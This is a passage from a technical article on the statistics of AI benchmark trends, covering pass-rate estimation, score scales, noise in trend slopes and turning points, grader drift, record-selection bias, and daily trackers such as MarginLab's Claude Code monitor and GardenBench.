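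Their estimate is biased upward when r, the number of passes required before testing stops, is small, and they set it as low as 1 or 2. If testing stops at the first pass, a lucky early pass produces a very high estimate. The average estimate is about 4.7% for a true rate of 1%, and about nine times the true rate when that rate is 0.01%. This inflates the weakest models' scores by the largest factor, which makes the trend look flatter. Requiring at least two passes and using (r − 1)/(K − 1), where K is the number of attempts, removes the bias if attempts are unlimited. The method is still unsuitable for multiple-choice questions, where guessing among four options already gives a 25% pass rate.

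Many researchers instead report pass@k, the share of items that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single item, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is now the chance that one attempt passes. Pass@k bends a trend in the opposite direction from all-or-nothing grading, with fast gains early and slow gains later. If p is 5%, the model has a 40% chance of at least one pass in ten attempts.

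Putting an observed pass rate into this formula gives a biased result, as simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirm. With ten attempts at the 5% item, the average estimate would be 28% instead of 40%. The standard remedy uses n attempts with c passes and calculates

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the probability that k randomly chosen attempts include no pass.

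### Flattening near 0% and 100%

Scores also flatten at the ends of the scale when each item has only one step. Test designers often describe this with a logistic curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

The left-hand side is the logit of the pass probability p. On the right, θ is the model's ability (in earlier sections, θ was its true score), b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the pass probability rises with ability.

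Suppose every item has discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0, and ability rises by one unit per release, from −4 to 4. The nine releases score 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. An analyst with only the first five scores would see progress speed up, and one with only the last five would see it slow down. The slope of a straight line fitted to part of the series depends on which part it covers.

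Plotting the logit of each score straightens this trend but doesn't restore lost precision. For a score p on n items, the standard error of the logit is 1/√(np(1 − p)). On 100 items it is 0.2 at a score of 50% and 0.7 at 98%, so a gain of one logit is five standard errors in the middle of the scale and 1.4 near the top.

Scores of exactly 0% and 100% have infinite logits. A common fix is to add half a pass and half a fail to the counts. A model that fails every item then gets a logit of −4.6 on a 50-item test and −5.3 on a 100-item test, so it would appear to get worse if the test doubled in length.

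The plain logit also assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%. Guessing sets a floor of 25% on four-option questions, and errors in the answer key set a ceiling. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, so the trend in scores levels off near there, even on the logit scale. A tester can rescale the scores so that the floor becomes 0% and the ceiling 100%, if both are known.

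A mixture of easy and hard items causes a different problem. Suppose half the items have a difficulty of −3 and the other half +3. As ability rises from −1 to 1, the score rises only from 45% to 55%, compared with 27% to 73% if all items had a difficulty of 0. In this range, the model already solves most of the easy items but few of the hard ones. The total score therefore plateaus in the middle of the scale, and so does its logit.

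For items with many steps, the logit can replace a false acceleration with a false slowdown. When per-step accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, the logit of the ten-step pass rate rises 4.5 times as much as the logit of the per-step accuracy. From 90% to 95%, it rises only 1.4 times as much. The log(−log) scale works better here, because

log(−log(pᵏ)) = log k + log(−log p)

The number of steps moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses this scale to model pass rates directly as a function of training compute. But the identity requires steps to be independent and equally hard, and the results from OSWorld 2.0 show that this is a poor description of long tasks.

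### Continuous scores during training

Developers have the most to gain from smoother scores, because their small or half-trained models often score close to zero. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten models with seven billion parameters that differed only in their random starting values, and saved 21 checkpoints of each. They scored all 210 checkpoints with pass/fail grades and, on most benchmarks, with a continuous score. For multiple-choice questions, the continuous score was a probability the model assigned to an answer, and for written answers it measured how low a probability the model assigned to the reference answer.

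Replacing pass/fail grades with continuous ones raised the signal-to-noise ratio on HumanEval from 6.8 to 124. This ratio is the average score divided by the standard deviation across the ten models. The rank correlation between scores and the order of training, which is 1 if every checkpoint beats the one before, also rose from 0.79 to 0.98.

Counting the guessing level as signal inflates the signal-to-noise ratios of multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, the ratio was 52 for accuracy and 348 for the continuous score, but the models were close to guessing on its four-option questions, with an accuracy of 25.9% and an average probability of 0.251. Counting only the part of the score above the guessing level reduces the ratios to 1.7 for accuracy and 1.5 for the continuous score. On PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, the ratios calculated this way are about 70 and 53. Most of the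 continuous score's apparent gain comes from dividing the guessing level, a large constant, by a small standard deviation.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the continuous score tracked training less closely than pass/fail grades did, with a rank correlation with training order of 0.30 compared with 0.74. This is probably because the continuous score depends on the exact wording of one reference solution, and a model can get better at solving problems while its solutions become less like that text.

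The format of a question can matter more than the grading. In standard MMLU, the model picks a letter from A to D. Madaan and colleagues also tested a format that left out the list of options and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each answer. The same ten models scored 37% on this format, and their scores rose steadily throughout training. On the standard format, a larger model trained for longer suddenly improved after about 800 billion tokens of text, in both accuracy and the continuous score. Pass/fail grading therefore did not create the jump, which probably had more to do with learning to answer by letter than with a sudden gain in knowledge.

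Heineman and colleagues tested whether smoother scores are useful in practice on a larger scale, with 465 models and 30 benchmarks. A developer who must choose between two training datasets often trains a small model on each and picks the dataset whose model scores higher. Heineman and colleagues measured how often the scores of large models trained on the same datasets put them in the same order, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

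Averaging each model's last few checkpoints raised this agreement from 68.9% to 71.3% for the 30-benchmark average. It also reduced the error in predicting a large model's score from small ones from 1.03% to 0.86%. These gains are modest but take little extra effort, since developers usually save the checkpoints anyway.

Continuous scores had a larger effect. Heineman and colleagues used bits per byte, the negative log probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. They defined signal as the spread of scores between models and noise as the variation between a model's late checkpoints. These definitions avoid the problem with guessing levels.

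| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Agreement on datasets, usual score | Agreement on datasets, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| Average of all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77% | 84% |

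They define agreement by comparing small and large models on the same score. The 90% for Minerva MATH therefore shows how well bits per byte in small models predicted bits per byte in large ones. This is easier than predicting which large model will solve more problems. Prediction error also rose on some benchmarks, from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading test, and from 3.5% to 18.6% on Jeopardy, a set of quiz questions.

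Dropping noisy parts of a benchmark also makes curves smoother. Keeping only the 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios improved agreement on datasets by 2.6 points. Some of the discarded subjects were faulty. Half of the 20 subjects with wrong answer keys or similar errors in at least 5% of questions were among the 20 noisiest. But the remaining score covers fewer fields, so a model that improved only in the discarded ones would show no progress.

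### Choosing items to suit the model

An item is most informative when the model has an even chance of passing it. Under the logistic curve, the information in one answer is a²p(1 − p), where a is the item's discrimination and p is the model's probability of passing. Information here means the inverse of the variance an ability estimate would have if it were based on that answer alone. An item that a model passes 98% of the time carries about a thirteenth as much information as an equally discriminating item that it passes half the time. Most items in a fixed test therefore give little information about very weak or very strong models.

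In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied a method from adaptive school exams. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of every item from the results of 102 existing models. During a test, the program estimates the model's ability after each answer, then picks the unused item that is most informative at that level. The final score is the estimated ability.

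They tested this on six models, with 61 to 94 checkpoints each, using six benchmarks. To measure roughness, they added up the absolute score changes between neighbouring checkpoints and divided the total by the net change over training, so a perfectly steady curve would score about 1.

| Method, 50 items per test | Roughness | Error in predicted rank on a related benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage correct | 19.1 | 15.2 places |
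| Random items, estimated ability | 15.7 | 11.1 places |
| Chosen items, estimated ability | 6.5 | 8.8 places |

Choosing the items removed most of the roughness, while the ability scale alone removed little. The better rank predictions matter because a score can be smooth without measuring anything useful. The method also reduced flattening. Late in the training of one model, OLMo2-7B, accuracy on 500 HellaSwag items only fluctuated, while estimated ability kept rising. Over the whole run, the rank correlation with training order was 0.91 for accuracy and 0.99 for ability.

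Madaan and colleagues had earlier warned against this family of methods. When they replaced full benchmarks with fixed sets of 100 items selected in a similar way, the standard deviation between identically trained models on HellaSwag rose from 0.2 to more than 2 points. Hofmann and colleagues also got rough curves from fixed selections, and they attributed the difference to choosing new items as the model improves.

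Adaptive tests bring back some data noise, because two checkpoints may answer different items and the tester then can't compare the checkpoints item by item. Adaptive tests also depend on the models used to calibrate the items. If none of those models solved a group of items, the method treats all the items in that group as equally hard. A new model stronger than all of the calibration models soon reaches that group, and the test can't distinguish between solving its easiest items and solving its hardest. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend recalibrating the items regularly with results from newer models.

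## Errors in trend slopes and false turning points

Measurement noise lowers autocorrelation, but estimated trend slopes are still correct on average. A single estimate can still be far off. In the running example, a month of daily tests can easily show a rise or fall of 4 points in a model that never changed.

### How noise gets into the slope

Leave out shared error and rounding, so that yₜ = θₜ + eₜ. The least-squares slope then splits into two parts:

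b = (slope of the true scores) + Σ (t − t̄)eₜ / Σ (t − t̄)²

The noise averages zero on every date, so its contribution to the slope averages zero as well. If the noise is independent from day to day with variance σ², that contribution has a variance of σ²/Σ (t − t̄)². For T equally spaced tests, the sum of squares is T(T² − 1)/12, which gives

Var(b) = 12σ² / (T(T² − 1))

With 50 new items a day, σ² is about 50. Over 30 days, the variance of the fitted slope is 600/26,970, or 0.022, so its standard error is about 0.15 points a day. Over the 29 days between the first and last tests, an error of that size amounts to 4.3 points.

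Testers usually have to estimate σ from the scatter of the scores, which raises the threshold for significance. According to *The significance of trends in long-term correlated records* (2014), if the noise is independent, the ratio of the slope to its estimated standard error follows Student's t distribution with T − 2 degrees of freedom. The 5% threshold is then 2.05 standard errors for 30 scores and 3.18 for five. The fitted line would have to rise or fall by almost 9 points in a month to count as significant.

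Longer series help, though less than the T³ in the formula suggests. The error in points per day shrinks quickly, but the error in the total change over the series shrinks only with the square root of T, to 2.6 points over 90 days and 1.3 over a year. Scores from dates far from the middle of the series affect the slope most. A tester who used the same 1,500 items on only the first and last days would cut the error from 4.3 points to 2.6, but a single bad day could then ruin the result.

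All this assumes that the horizontal axis is exact, as test dates are. Analysts also plot scores against training compute, which outsiders often have to estimate. Errors in the explanatory variable bias the slope towards zero, as *Some Aspects of Measurement Error in Linear Regression of Astronomical Data* (2007) explains. Noisy compute estimates therefore make the gain from extra compute look smaller than it is.

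### Real wandering and the wrong correction

The 4.3-point error bar is right for a tester who asks whether the model improved during that particular month. A tester who wants to extend the line into the next month needs to know whether the trend will last, so fluctuations in the true score also count as error. The running example has no lasting trend, yet a line fitted to 30 days of true scores typically rises or falls by 4.2 points. Measurement noise and these fluctuations together give a standard error of 6.1 points, which testing more items per day cannot reduce below 4.2.

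Climate researchers deal with the same problem. Foster and Rahmstorf (2011), in *Global temperature evolution 1979–2010*, multiply the textbook variance of a slope by

ν = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

where ρₖ is the autocorrelation at lag k. For noisy scores whose true persistence is φ, the sum works out to

ν = 1 + 2ρ₁/(1 − φ)

In the running example this is 2.22, the same as for the long-run average. A tester who relies only on the measured lag 1 autocorrelation of 0.12 would again use 1.28. Foster and Rahmstorf also found, in monthly temperatures, that correcting with the lag 1 value alone left the error bars too narrow. They had 32 years of monthly data, which was enough to estimate φ from the ratio of the first two autocorrelations.

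The factor of 2.22 applies to slopes only in long series. A slope depends on the difference between late and early scores, so a deviation that lasts longer than the whole series shifts both and cancels out. In the running example, the factor is 1.7 over 30 days and 2.0 over 90 days. In *Revisiting simple linear regression with autocorrelated errors*, Lee and Lund (2004) derive exact slope variances for several kinds of autocorrelation and give an example in which stronger autocorrelation does not increase the variance.

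The table shows the standard error of the total change over the series in the running example. The textbook column uses the observed scores' standard deviation of 7.7 points.

| Length of series | Measurement noise only | Textbook formula | Corrected with the measured 0.12 | Correct value for a lasting trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4.3 points | 4.7 points | 5.3 points | 6.1 points |
| 90 days | 2.6 points | 2.8 points | 3.1 points | 3.9 points |
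| 365 days | 1.3 points | 1.4 points | 1.6 points | 2.0 points |

Over 90 days, a tester who uses the textbook formula at the 5% level will falsely report a lasting trend about 17% of the time. The correction with 0.12 only lowers this to 12%.

The moving-block bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a slope without the formulas. *Guidance note on best statistical practices for TOAR analyses* (2023) outlines the method for trends in autocorrelated data. The analyst resamples runs of consecutive values instead of single values, which preserves the autocorrelation within each run, and measures how much the slope varies across the resamples. The runs have to be longer than the autocorrelation lasts, so a short series may contain few of them. A month of scores, for example, contains only three separate runs of ten days.

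It may be more useful to remove the effects of whatever makes the scores fluctuate around the trend. Foster and Rahmstorf estimated the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and solar variation together with the temperature trend, and the trend's standard error for one satellite record fell from 0.044 to 0.015 degrees per decade. A benchmark tester could similarly include server load, or the daily scores of a second model on the same service, when estimating the trend.

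### Errors that every score shares

Shared error adds its own slope to the result:

bias = Σ (t − t̄)sₜ / Σ (t − t̄)²

A measurement error sₜ that is the same on every date does not bias the trend slope, but one that grows by g points a day biases it by exactly g points a day.

Chatbot Arena voters' standards drifted by 1.71 points a month. If a grader became stricter at that rate, an unchanging model would seem to lose about 5 points in 90 days. This false decline would be about two standard errors with 50 new items a day and six with 500, so a larger test would make it look more statistically significant.

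A sudden change in the error affects the slope most when it comes in the middle of the series. If the error jumps once by Δ after a fraction π of a long series, it adds 6π(1 − π)Δ to the rise of the fitted line from one end to the other. The most lenient and the strictest of the graders that Patel and colleagues compared were 8.2 points apart. Switching between them halfway through the series would change the fitted rise by 12.3 points, more than the jump itself. Switching with a tenth of the series left would change it by 4.4 points.

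A new version of a benchmark can stretch the scale instead of shifting it. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared the time horizons of seven models on two versions of a test by the research group METR. On a logarithmic scale, a difference of 1 between two models on the old version became 1.21 on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). If horizons doubled every six months on the old version, they would double about every five months on the new one, with the same models. The size of the stretch is uncertain because the comparison includes only seven models. Costa's simple regression also ignores noise in the old horizons, which by itself would make the estimate too low.

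Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, checks for grader drift by having the current grader regularly rescore some of a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The tested model cannot affect these answers, so any change in the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores must come from the grader. The method detected a silent switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs. A stricter grading prompt was harder to diagnose because it also triggered the alarm meant to detect a worse product. Li's rule correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 240 on another, where the prompt shifted the scores more.

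### Ties in rank-based tests

Some analysts prefer trend statistics that a few extreme scores can't dominate. *Prevailing climatic trends and runoff response from Hindukush-Karakoram-Himalaya, upper Indus basin* (2015) uses two common ones. The Theil–Sen slope is the median of the slopes between all pairs of points. The Mann–Kendall test is based on the number of pairs in which the later score is higher, minus the number in which it is lower.

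Theil–Sen and least-squares slopes can both be wrong when coarse scores produce many ties. In an earlier example, a true score rose from 49.4% to 49.6% over three months, and the published percentage switched from 49% to 50% halfway. Just over half of all pairs of days then differ, and the Theil–Sen line rises by 1.1 points. If the true score had started and ended about 0.03 points lower, the switch would have come after 60 days instead of 45. Only 45% of pairs would differ, so the median slope would be exactly zero. Least squares gives a rise of 1.5 points in the first case and 1.3 in the second. None of these estimates is close to the true rise of 0.2 points, but the Theil–Sen estimate is much more sensitive to the small shift in the true score.

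Ties reduce the variance that the Mann–Kendall count (rising pairs minus falling pairs) has when there is no trend. For T scores without ties, this variance is T(T − 1)(2T + 5)/18. Each group of g equal scores lowers it by g(g − 1)(2g + 5)/18. Suppose a safety test finds no failures for 27 days and then one failure on each of the next three days. The count is 81. The formula without ties gives a standard deviation of 56, so the count is only 1.4 standard deviations above zero. Correcting for ties reduces the standard deviation to 29, which puts the count 2.8 standard deviations above zero.

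Even the corrected calculation relies on a bell curve, which fits poorly when nearly all scores are equal. Three bad days can fall among 30 in 4,060 ways, and only two are this extreme, with the bad days all at the start or all at the end. The exact p-value is about 0.0005, a tenth of the bell-curve value. When failures are rare, testers should count arrangements this way or fit a model to the raw counts.

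The Mann–Kendall test also assumes independent scores. The study of the Indus basin alternately estimates the slope and the lag 1 autocorrelation until both stop changing, then removes the autocorrelated part before the test. In the running example, this would remove a persistence of 0.12 when the true value is 0.8, so the slope's variance in a long series would still be 1.7 times what the test assumes.

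### Searching for a turning point

A change in slope is much harder to measure than a slope. If a tester splits a series in half and fits a line to each part, each slope has eight times the variance of the whole-series slope, because halving T divides T³ by eight. The difference between the two slopes has 16 times the variance of the whole-series slope, and therefore four times its standard error. In the running example, noise alone would give the change in slope a standard error of 0.6 points a day over a 30-day series.

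Fitting a smooth curve similarly makes estimates less precise. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) adds a curved term to a straight line and finds that keeping the linear term multiplies the standard error of the curved term by about 4 for a quadratic and about 20 for t log t. These curves are almost straight over the period studied, so their effects are hard to separate from the linear trend.

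An analyst who doesn't know when a change happened will try many dates and keep the one with the biggest contrast, which adds false positives. In a long series of independent scores, a search for a jump over the middle 70% of dates needs a threshold of about 3 standard errors, not 1.96, to keep false positives at 5%.

Ho and colleagues measured how often this goes wrong. They simulated AI progress at a constant rate, fitted two joined lines with the break placed where the fit was best, and counted an acceleration if the second line was sufficiently steeper. On average, 38% of the simulations without any acceleration gave a false alarm, and the rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the observation period. When progress did accelerate, noise affected detection more than the size of the acceleration did. Increasing the noise eightfold made detection take about four times as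 long. They recommend the method only for flagging periods that deserve a closer look, and the same caution applies to the disputed acceleration it placed in April 2024.

Simulation is also the best remedy. The study of temperature acceleration generates artificial series with a straight trend and the same noise autocorrelation as the real data, then sets the threshold so that few of them pass. To test a turning point, the analyst must search each simulated series over all the dates searched in the real one. The weak point for a benchmark series is the noise model, since simulations with a persistence of 0.12 would wander too little and the resulting threshold would be too low.

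Comparing several series provides another check. Foster and Rahmstorf tested five temperature records for acceleration and found one significant result (p = 0.03), which they didn't believe because none of the other records showed acceleration. Five independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time. They also plotted the slope for every starting year from 1979 to 2005, so readers can see whether a conclusion depends on one convenient starting year.

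### Looking every day

A tester who checks for a decline every morning is also searching, one date at a time. How fast false alarms build up depends on whether each check uses all the data so far or only that day's scores. *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives figures calculated by Armitage and colleagues in 1969 for checks that use all the data so far. The figure for ten checks comes from a 1974 article by Klim McPherson, described in the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

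| Number of looks at the 5% level | False alarm, all data so far | False alarm, new data each time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | nearly 20% | 40% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 100% |

Li simulated the common practice of comparing a grader with human scores over a rolling window and repeating a test at the 5% significance level after every new observation. The monitor raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

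Some monitoring tools give false alarms on small samples even when the data are checked only once. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) ran several on unchanged data for 30 days. One of them, the population stability index, raised an alarm almost every day when it had fewer than about 200 samples. The index sorts values into bins and adds up the differences between two periods, counting every difference as positive, so chance differences accumulate. With ten bins and 100 values in each period, an unchanged process has an average index of about 0.18, and many users treat anything above 0.1 as a warning.

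If the number of looks is fixed in advance, the tester can use a stricter threshold. McPherson found that a significance level of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The Pocock correction also uses the same level at every look, 2.2% for three looks. The O'Brien–Fleming correction is very strict at first (3.47 standard errors at the first of three looks) and close to the usual threshold at the end (2.00), so a tester who expects to use all the data loses little statistical power.

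Monitoring of a public service has no set end, so Li's method uses a kind of betting. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each new observation that something has changed, at odds that would be fair if nothing had. Without a change, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester checks. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) proves the same kind of guarantee for a monitor of probability forecasts. It also points out that daily checks at the 5% level will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year.

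The guarantee covers only the hypothesis that the tester bets against. If that hypothesis is an expected score of 50% every day, the running example violates it, because the true score wanders. An alarm may then be a correct response to a bad fortnight without being evidence of a lasting decline.

### Plotting only the records

Charts of AI progress often show only the models that set a record at release, which favours lucky scores. If five models are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the best score is on average 1.16σ above the true level. On a 50-item test, where σ is 7 points, this excess is about 8 points. The average excess is 0.56σ for two models, 1.54σ for ten and 1.87σ for twenty.

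The top score on a real leaderboard is inflated somewhat less than independent noise would imply, because the models answer the same items and only the noise that differs between them matters. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this inflation by drawing random samples of tasks from a benchmark, ranking the models on each sample, and measuring how far the winner's score in the sample exceeded its score on the full test. They then scaled the result to the full number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, where two systems shared the lead with 79.2%, the estimated inflation was 0.9 points, compared with 2.1 for five equally good models with independent binomial noise.

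The excess was larger on small tests, at 3.1 and 3.9 points on two benchmarks with 50 tasks each. To check the method, Xu and colleagues chose winners on half of the tasks and scored them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the average error in the winner's score was 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 after it. Their estimates leave out random variation between runs of the same model, and developers who publish the best of several runs inflate the scores further.

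A constant excess raises the whole line of records without changing its slope. The excess is constant when every record is the best of about the same number of close competitors, on a test with the same noise. If the number of close competitors grows from two to twenty, the excess grows by 1.3σ and progress looks faster. If the noise shrinks because the test gets more items or scores approach 100%, the excess falls and progress looks slower.

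False progress is especially likely at the start of a series. The first model has no competitors, so its score is not biased upward by selection. If four equally good models follow one after another, the average record rises to 0.56σ above the true level after the second model, 0.85σ after the third, 1.03σ after the fourth and 1.16σ after the fifth. The record rises even though the models have not improved, because noise can raise a record but never lower it.

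How much this matters depends on the size of real progress. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the leading models gained 0.55 units a year, based on a trend fitted only to record-setting models. With noise of 0.05 units, a value they use in their simulations, an increase from two to twenty close competitors over three years would add about 0.02 units a year, or 4% of the slope. Luck can account for a much larger share of the gains over shorter periods. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9 points that Xu and colleagues attribute to selection.

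Testers can remove most of the excess by retesting each new record holder on fresh items and plotting only the second score. Choosing models by a fixed rule, such as including each company's main release, also works because the choice doesn't depend on the scores.

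## Daily tests of deployed models

Users of AI services often suspect that a company has quietly made a model worse. A few public trackers check for this by running the same benchmark on a service every day. Daily testing is expensive, so these benchmarks are small, and the noise in their scores is often as large as the decline that users suspect.

### A four-point fall in Claude Code

MarginLab, a group with no ties to the AI developers, tests Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code on 50 tasks a day. It selected the tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of programming problems, to limit the risk that models saw the answers in training. MarginLab built the tracker after Anthropic published an account of several faults that had degraded its models in 2025. According to the description quoted in qwesr123's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, MarginLab always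 runs the latest release of Claude Code. The tool can therefore change even when the model doesn't.

In late January 2026, the tracker showed a pass rate of 54% for the past month, compared with a baseline of 58%. The monthly figure came from 655 runs, and MarginLab labelled the drop statistically significant. Programmers debated the result in a Hacker News thread, which frontpage reproduces.

If the baseline is exactly 58%, the binomial standard error for 655 runs is 1.9 points. A fall must then exceed 3.8 points to be significant, so a fall of 4 points is only just significant (p = 0.04).

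One commenter objected that MarginLab seemed to ignore the error in the baseline, which also comes from a limited number of runs. If the baseline came from another 655 runs, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 points, and a fall would have to exceed 5.4 points to be significant. For a fall of 4 points to be significant, the baseline would have to come from about 6,000 runs, or four months of testing. Another commenter asked why the chart began on 8 January, since unusually high scores at the start would make later scores look like a decline. The simplest explanation is that MarginLab began testing then, in which case it had little data for a baseline.

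However, these calculations treat every run as a new task. If MarginLab gives Claude Code the same 50 tasks each day, only prediction noise varies between days. Under Wang's U-shaped curve, that halves the variance. With a baseline of 655 runs, the standard error of the difference is then 1.9 points again, and the fall is narrowly significant. MarginLab's formula would then ignore the noise in the baseline and overstate the noise in the daily scores, and the two errors would cancel out.

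Readers can use the daily scores to check which noise figure is right. Over a period without a lasting change, the scores should have a standard deviation of about 7 points if the binomial formula holds and about 5 points under the U-shaped curve. A larger standard deviation would suggest that something affects many tasks on the same day, such as overloaded servers.

Whether the fall is significant also depends on how often people check the data. For a visitor who checks the accumulating data on ten days, the threshold should be about 2.6 standard errors. This fall would be 2.1 standard errors even if the baseline were exact.

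Another commenter in the thread made a weaker objection, that the fall could not be significant because the 95% intervals around the daily scores nearly always included the baseline. Each daily interval extends about 14 points either way, so if thirteen daily scores were each 4 points low, all their intervals would include the baseline, but their average could still be significantly low.

### A confirmed bug

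Claude Code had a real fault at the time. A member of its development team replied in the thread on frontpage that Anthropic had introduced a bug on 26 January and removed it on 28 January. The bug was in the harness, the software around the model that manages its instructions and tools.

The bug can explain only part of the monthly fall. It affected at most three daily tests, or about 150 of the 655 runs. To lower the monthly average by 4 points, it would have had to lower the scores on those days by about 17 points. A fall of 8 points on each of the three days would have reduced the average by less than 2 points.

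The episode therefore doesn't validate the tracker's alarm, even though users were right that something had gone wrong. To test whether the fault caused the alarm, MarginLab could rerun the tasks with the faulty version of Claude Code and the version before it. Running each version several times on the same day would also separate the effect of the software from that of the servers.

Commenters disagreed about whether a tracker should count the effects of busy servers. A wrong answer is just as wrong for the user if heavy traffic caused it, but a user who gets an error message can try again later. A tracker that counts both as failures combines answer quality and service availability in one score.

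### How large a decline a daily test can detect

If the true decline is exactly as large as the significance threshold, a test will miss it half the time, because chance will push the observed decline below the threshold. For an 80% chance of detection, the true decline must be 2.8 standard errors of the difference, rather than the 1.96 needed for significance.

The table compares two periods of equal length with the same tasks in both, assuming a pass rate of 58% and prediction noise that makes up half of the binomial variance.

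| Runs in each period | Smallest significant fall | Fall detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | 13.7 points | 19.6 points |
| 350 (one week) | 5.2 points | 7.4 points |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | 2.6 points | 3.7 points |
| 1,500 (300 tasks, five times in one day) | 2.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 3,000 (300 tasks, ten times in one day) | 1.8 points | 2.5 points |

The last two rows follow a suggestion by one of the creators of SWE-bench, the benchmark family from which the tasks come, to run 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Testing at that scale would detect in a day a change that now takes a month to detect. MarginLab has estimated that its 50 daily runs would cost $100 to $150 at Anthropic's usage rates, so running 300 tasks five times, or 1,500 runs, would cost at least $3,000 a day.

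In Anthropic's investigation of the complaints in spring 2026, one test showed a 3% drop. A tracker that runs 50 tasks a day would need about six weeks of data from before the change and six weeks from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size. By then, the company may have fixed the problem or released a new model.

According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, MarginLab's thresholds are 13.8 points for a day (50 runs), 4.8 for a week (350 runs) and 2.3 for four weeks (1,400 runs). Under the binomial formula, a one-day threshold of 13.8 points implies 5.2 for a week and 2.6 for four weeks, so the published weekly and four-week thresholds look slightly too low.

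The daily threshold may instead be too strict. With fixed tasks and a well-measured baseline, daily noise of 5 points would justify a threshold of about 10 points. That threshold would detect a one-day fall of 10 points about half the time, while a threshold of 13.7 points would detect it only 23% of the time. The stricter threshold does give fewer false alarms: over 30 days without any change, the chance of at least one would be about 15%, compared with 79% for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate each day.

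MarginLab also reports running time, cost, the number of tokens and how often the model uses its tools. These figures may reveal some changes sooner than the pass rate does. For example, one of Anthropic's changes in spring 2026 lowered the default level of reasoning. A lower level should reduce how much text the model produces on nearly every task, including those it still passes. But a model that writes less may be worse or merely more efficient.

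### Fifteen days of GardenBench

GardenBench covers more models than MarginLab and uses easier, cheaper questions. Its tasks include identifying birds, decoding ciphers, solving logic puzzles and reading a transit map. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues found no consistent trend in their 15 days of scores from August 2026, but took the daily fluctuations as signs of real change. They did not compare the fluctuations with the noise expected from so few questions.

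The benchmark has 11 groups of questions, called suites. Seven of them use images, which the two DeepSeek models and Cohere's Command R+ cannot process. Those three models therefore answered 35 questions a day, while the others answered about 105.

The daily score averages the suite scores without weighting them by suite size, which amplifies the noise. The smallest suite, Self-Check, has five questions about the model and its situation, such as today's date. One changed answer in Self-Check moves the daily score by 5 points for a model that takes only the four text suites, and by 1.8 points for a model that takes all 11 suites.

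The expected noise follows from the suite sizes and each model's accuracy. If S is the number of suites, and suite j has nⱼ questions and accuracy pⱼ, the binomial variance of the daily score is

(1/S²) Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/nⱼ

The table applies this formula to one model from each group. Where the published results give no accuracy for a suite, the table uses an estimate based on the model's averages. The third row uses half the binomial variance, as under Wang's U-shaped curve, because the questions are the same every day.

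| | DeepSeek V4 Flash (4 suites) | GPT-5.6 Sol (11 suites) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 82% | 73% |
| Binomial noise | 6.7 points | 3.2 points |
| Noise with the same questions each day | 4.7 points | 2.3 points |
| Expected gap between the highest and lowest of 15 scores | 16 points | 8 points |

Even if neither model changed, DeepSeek's scores should vary about twice as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Consistent with this, Cummins-Mburu and colleagues found that the two DeepSeek models fluctuated the most. Command R+ also took only the text suites, but they did not list it among the most variable models. It failed every cipher and puzzle, so only 13 questions could change its score, and its score would vary little if it nearly always gave the same answers to those.

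Changes in ranking are also weak evidence of real change. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%. The difference between two such scores on one day has noise of about 3.2 points, so if those averages are the true scores, GPT-5.5 should score higher on almost 40% of the days when both are tested. It scored higher on 23 and 26 August.

Some of the apparent stability may come from the testing schedule. Claude Opus 5 was one of the models that looked stable, but according to the schedule it was tested only once a week, and two or three scores usually span a narrower range than 15 do.

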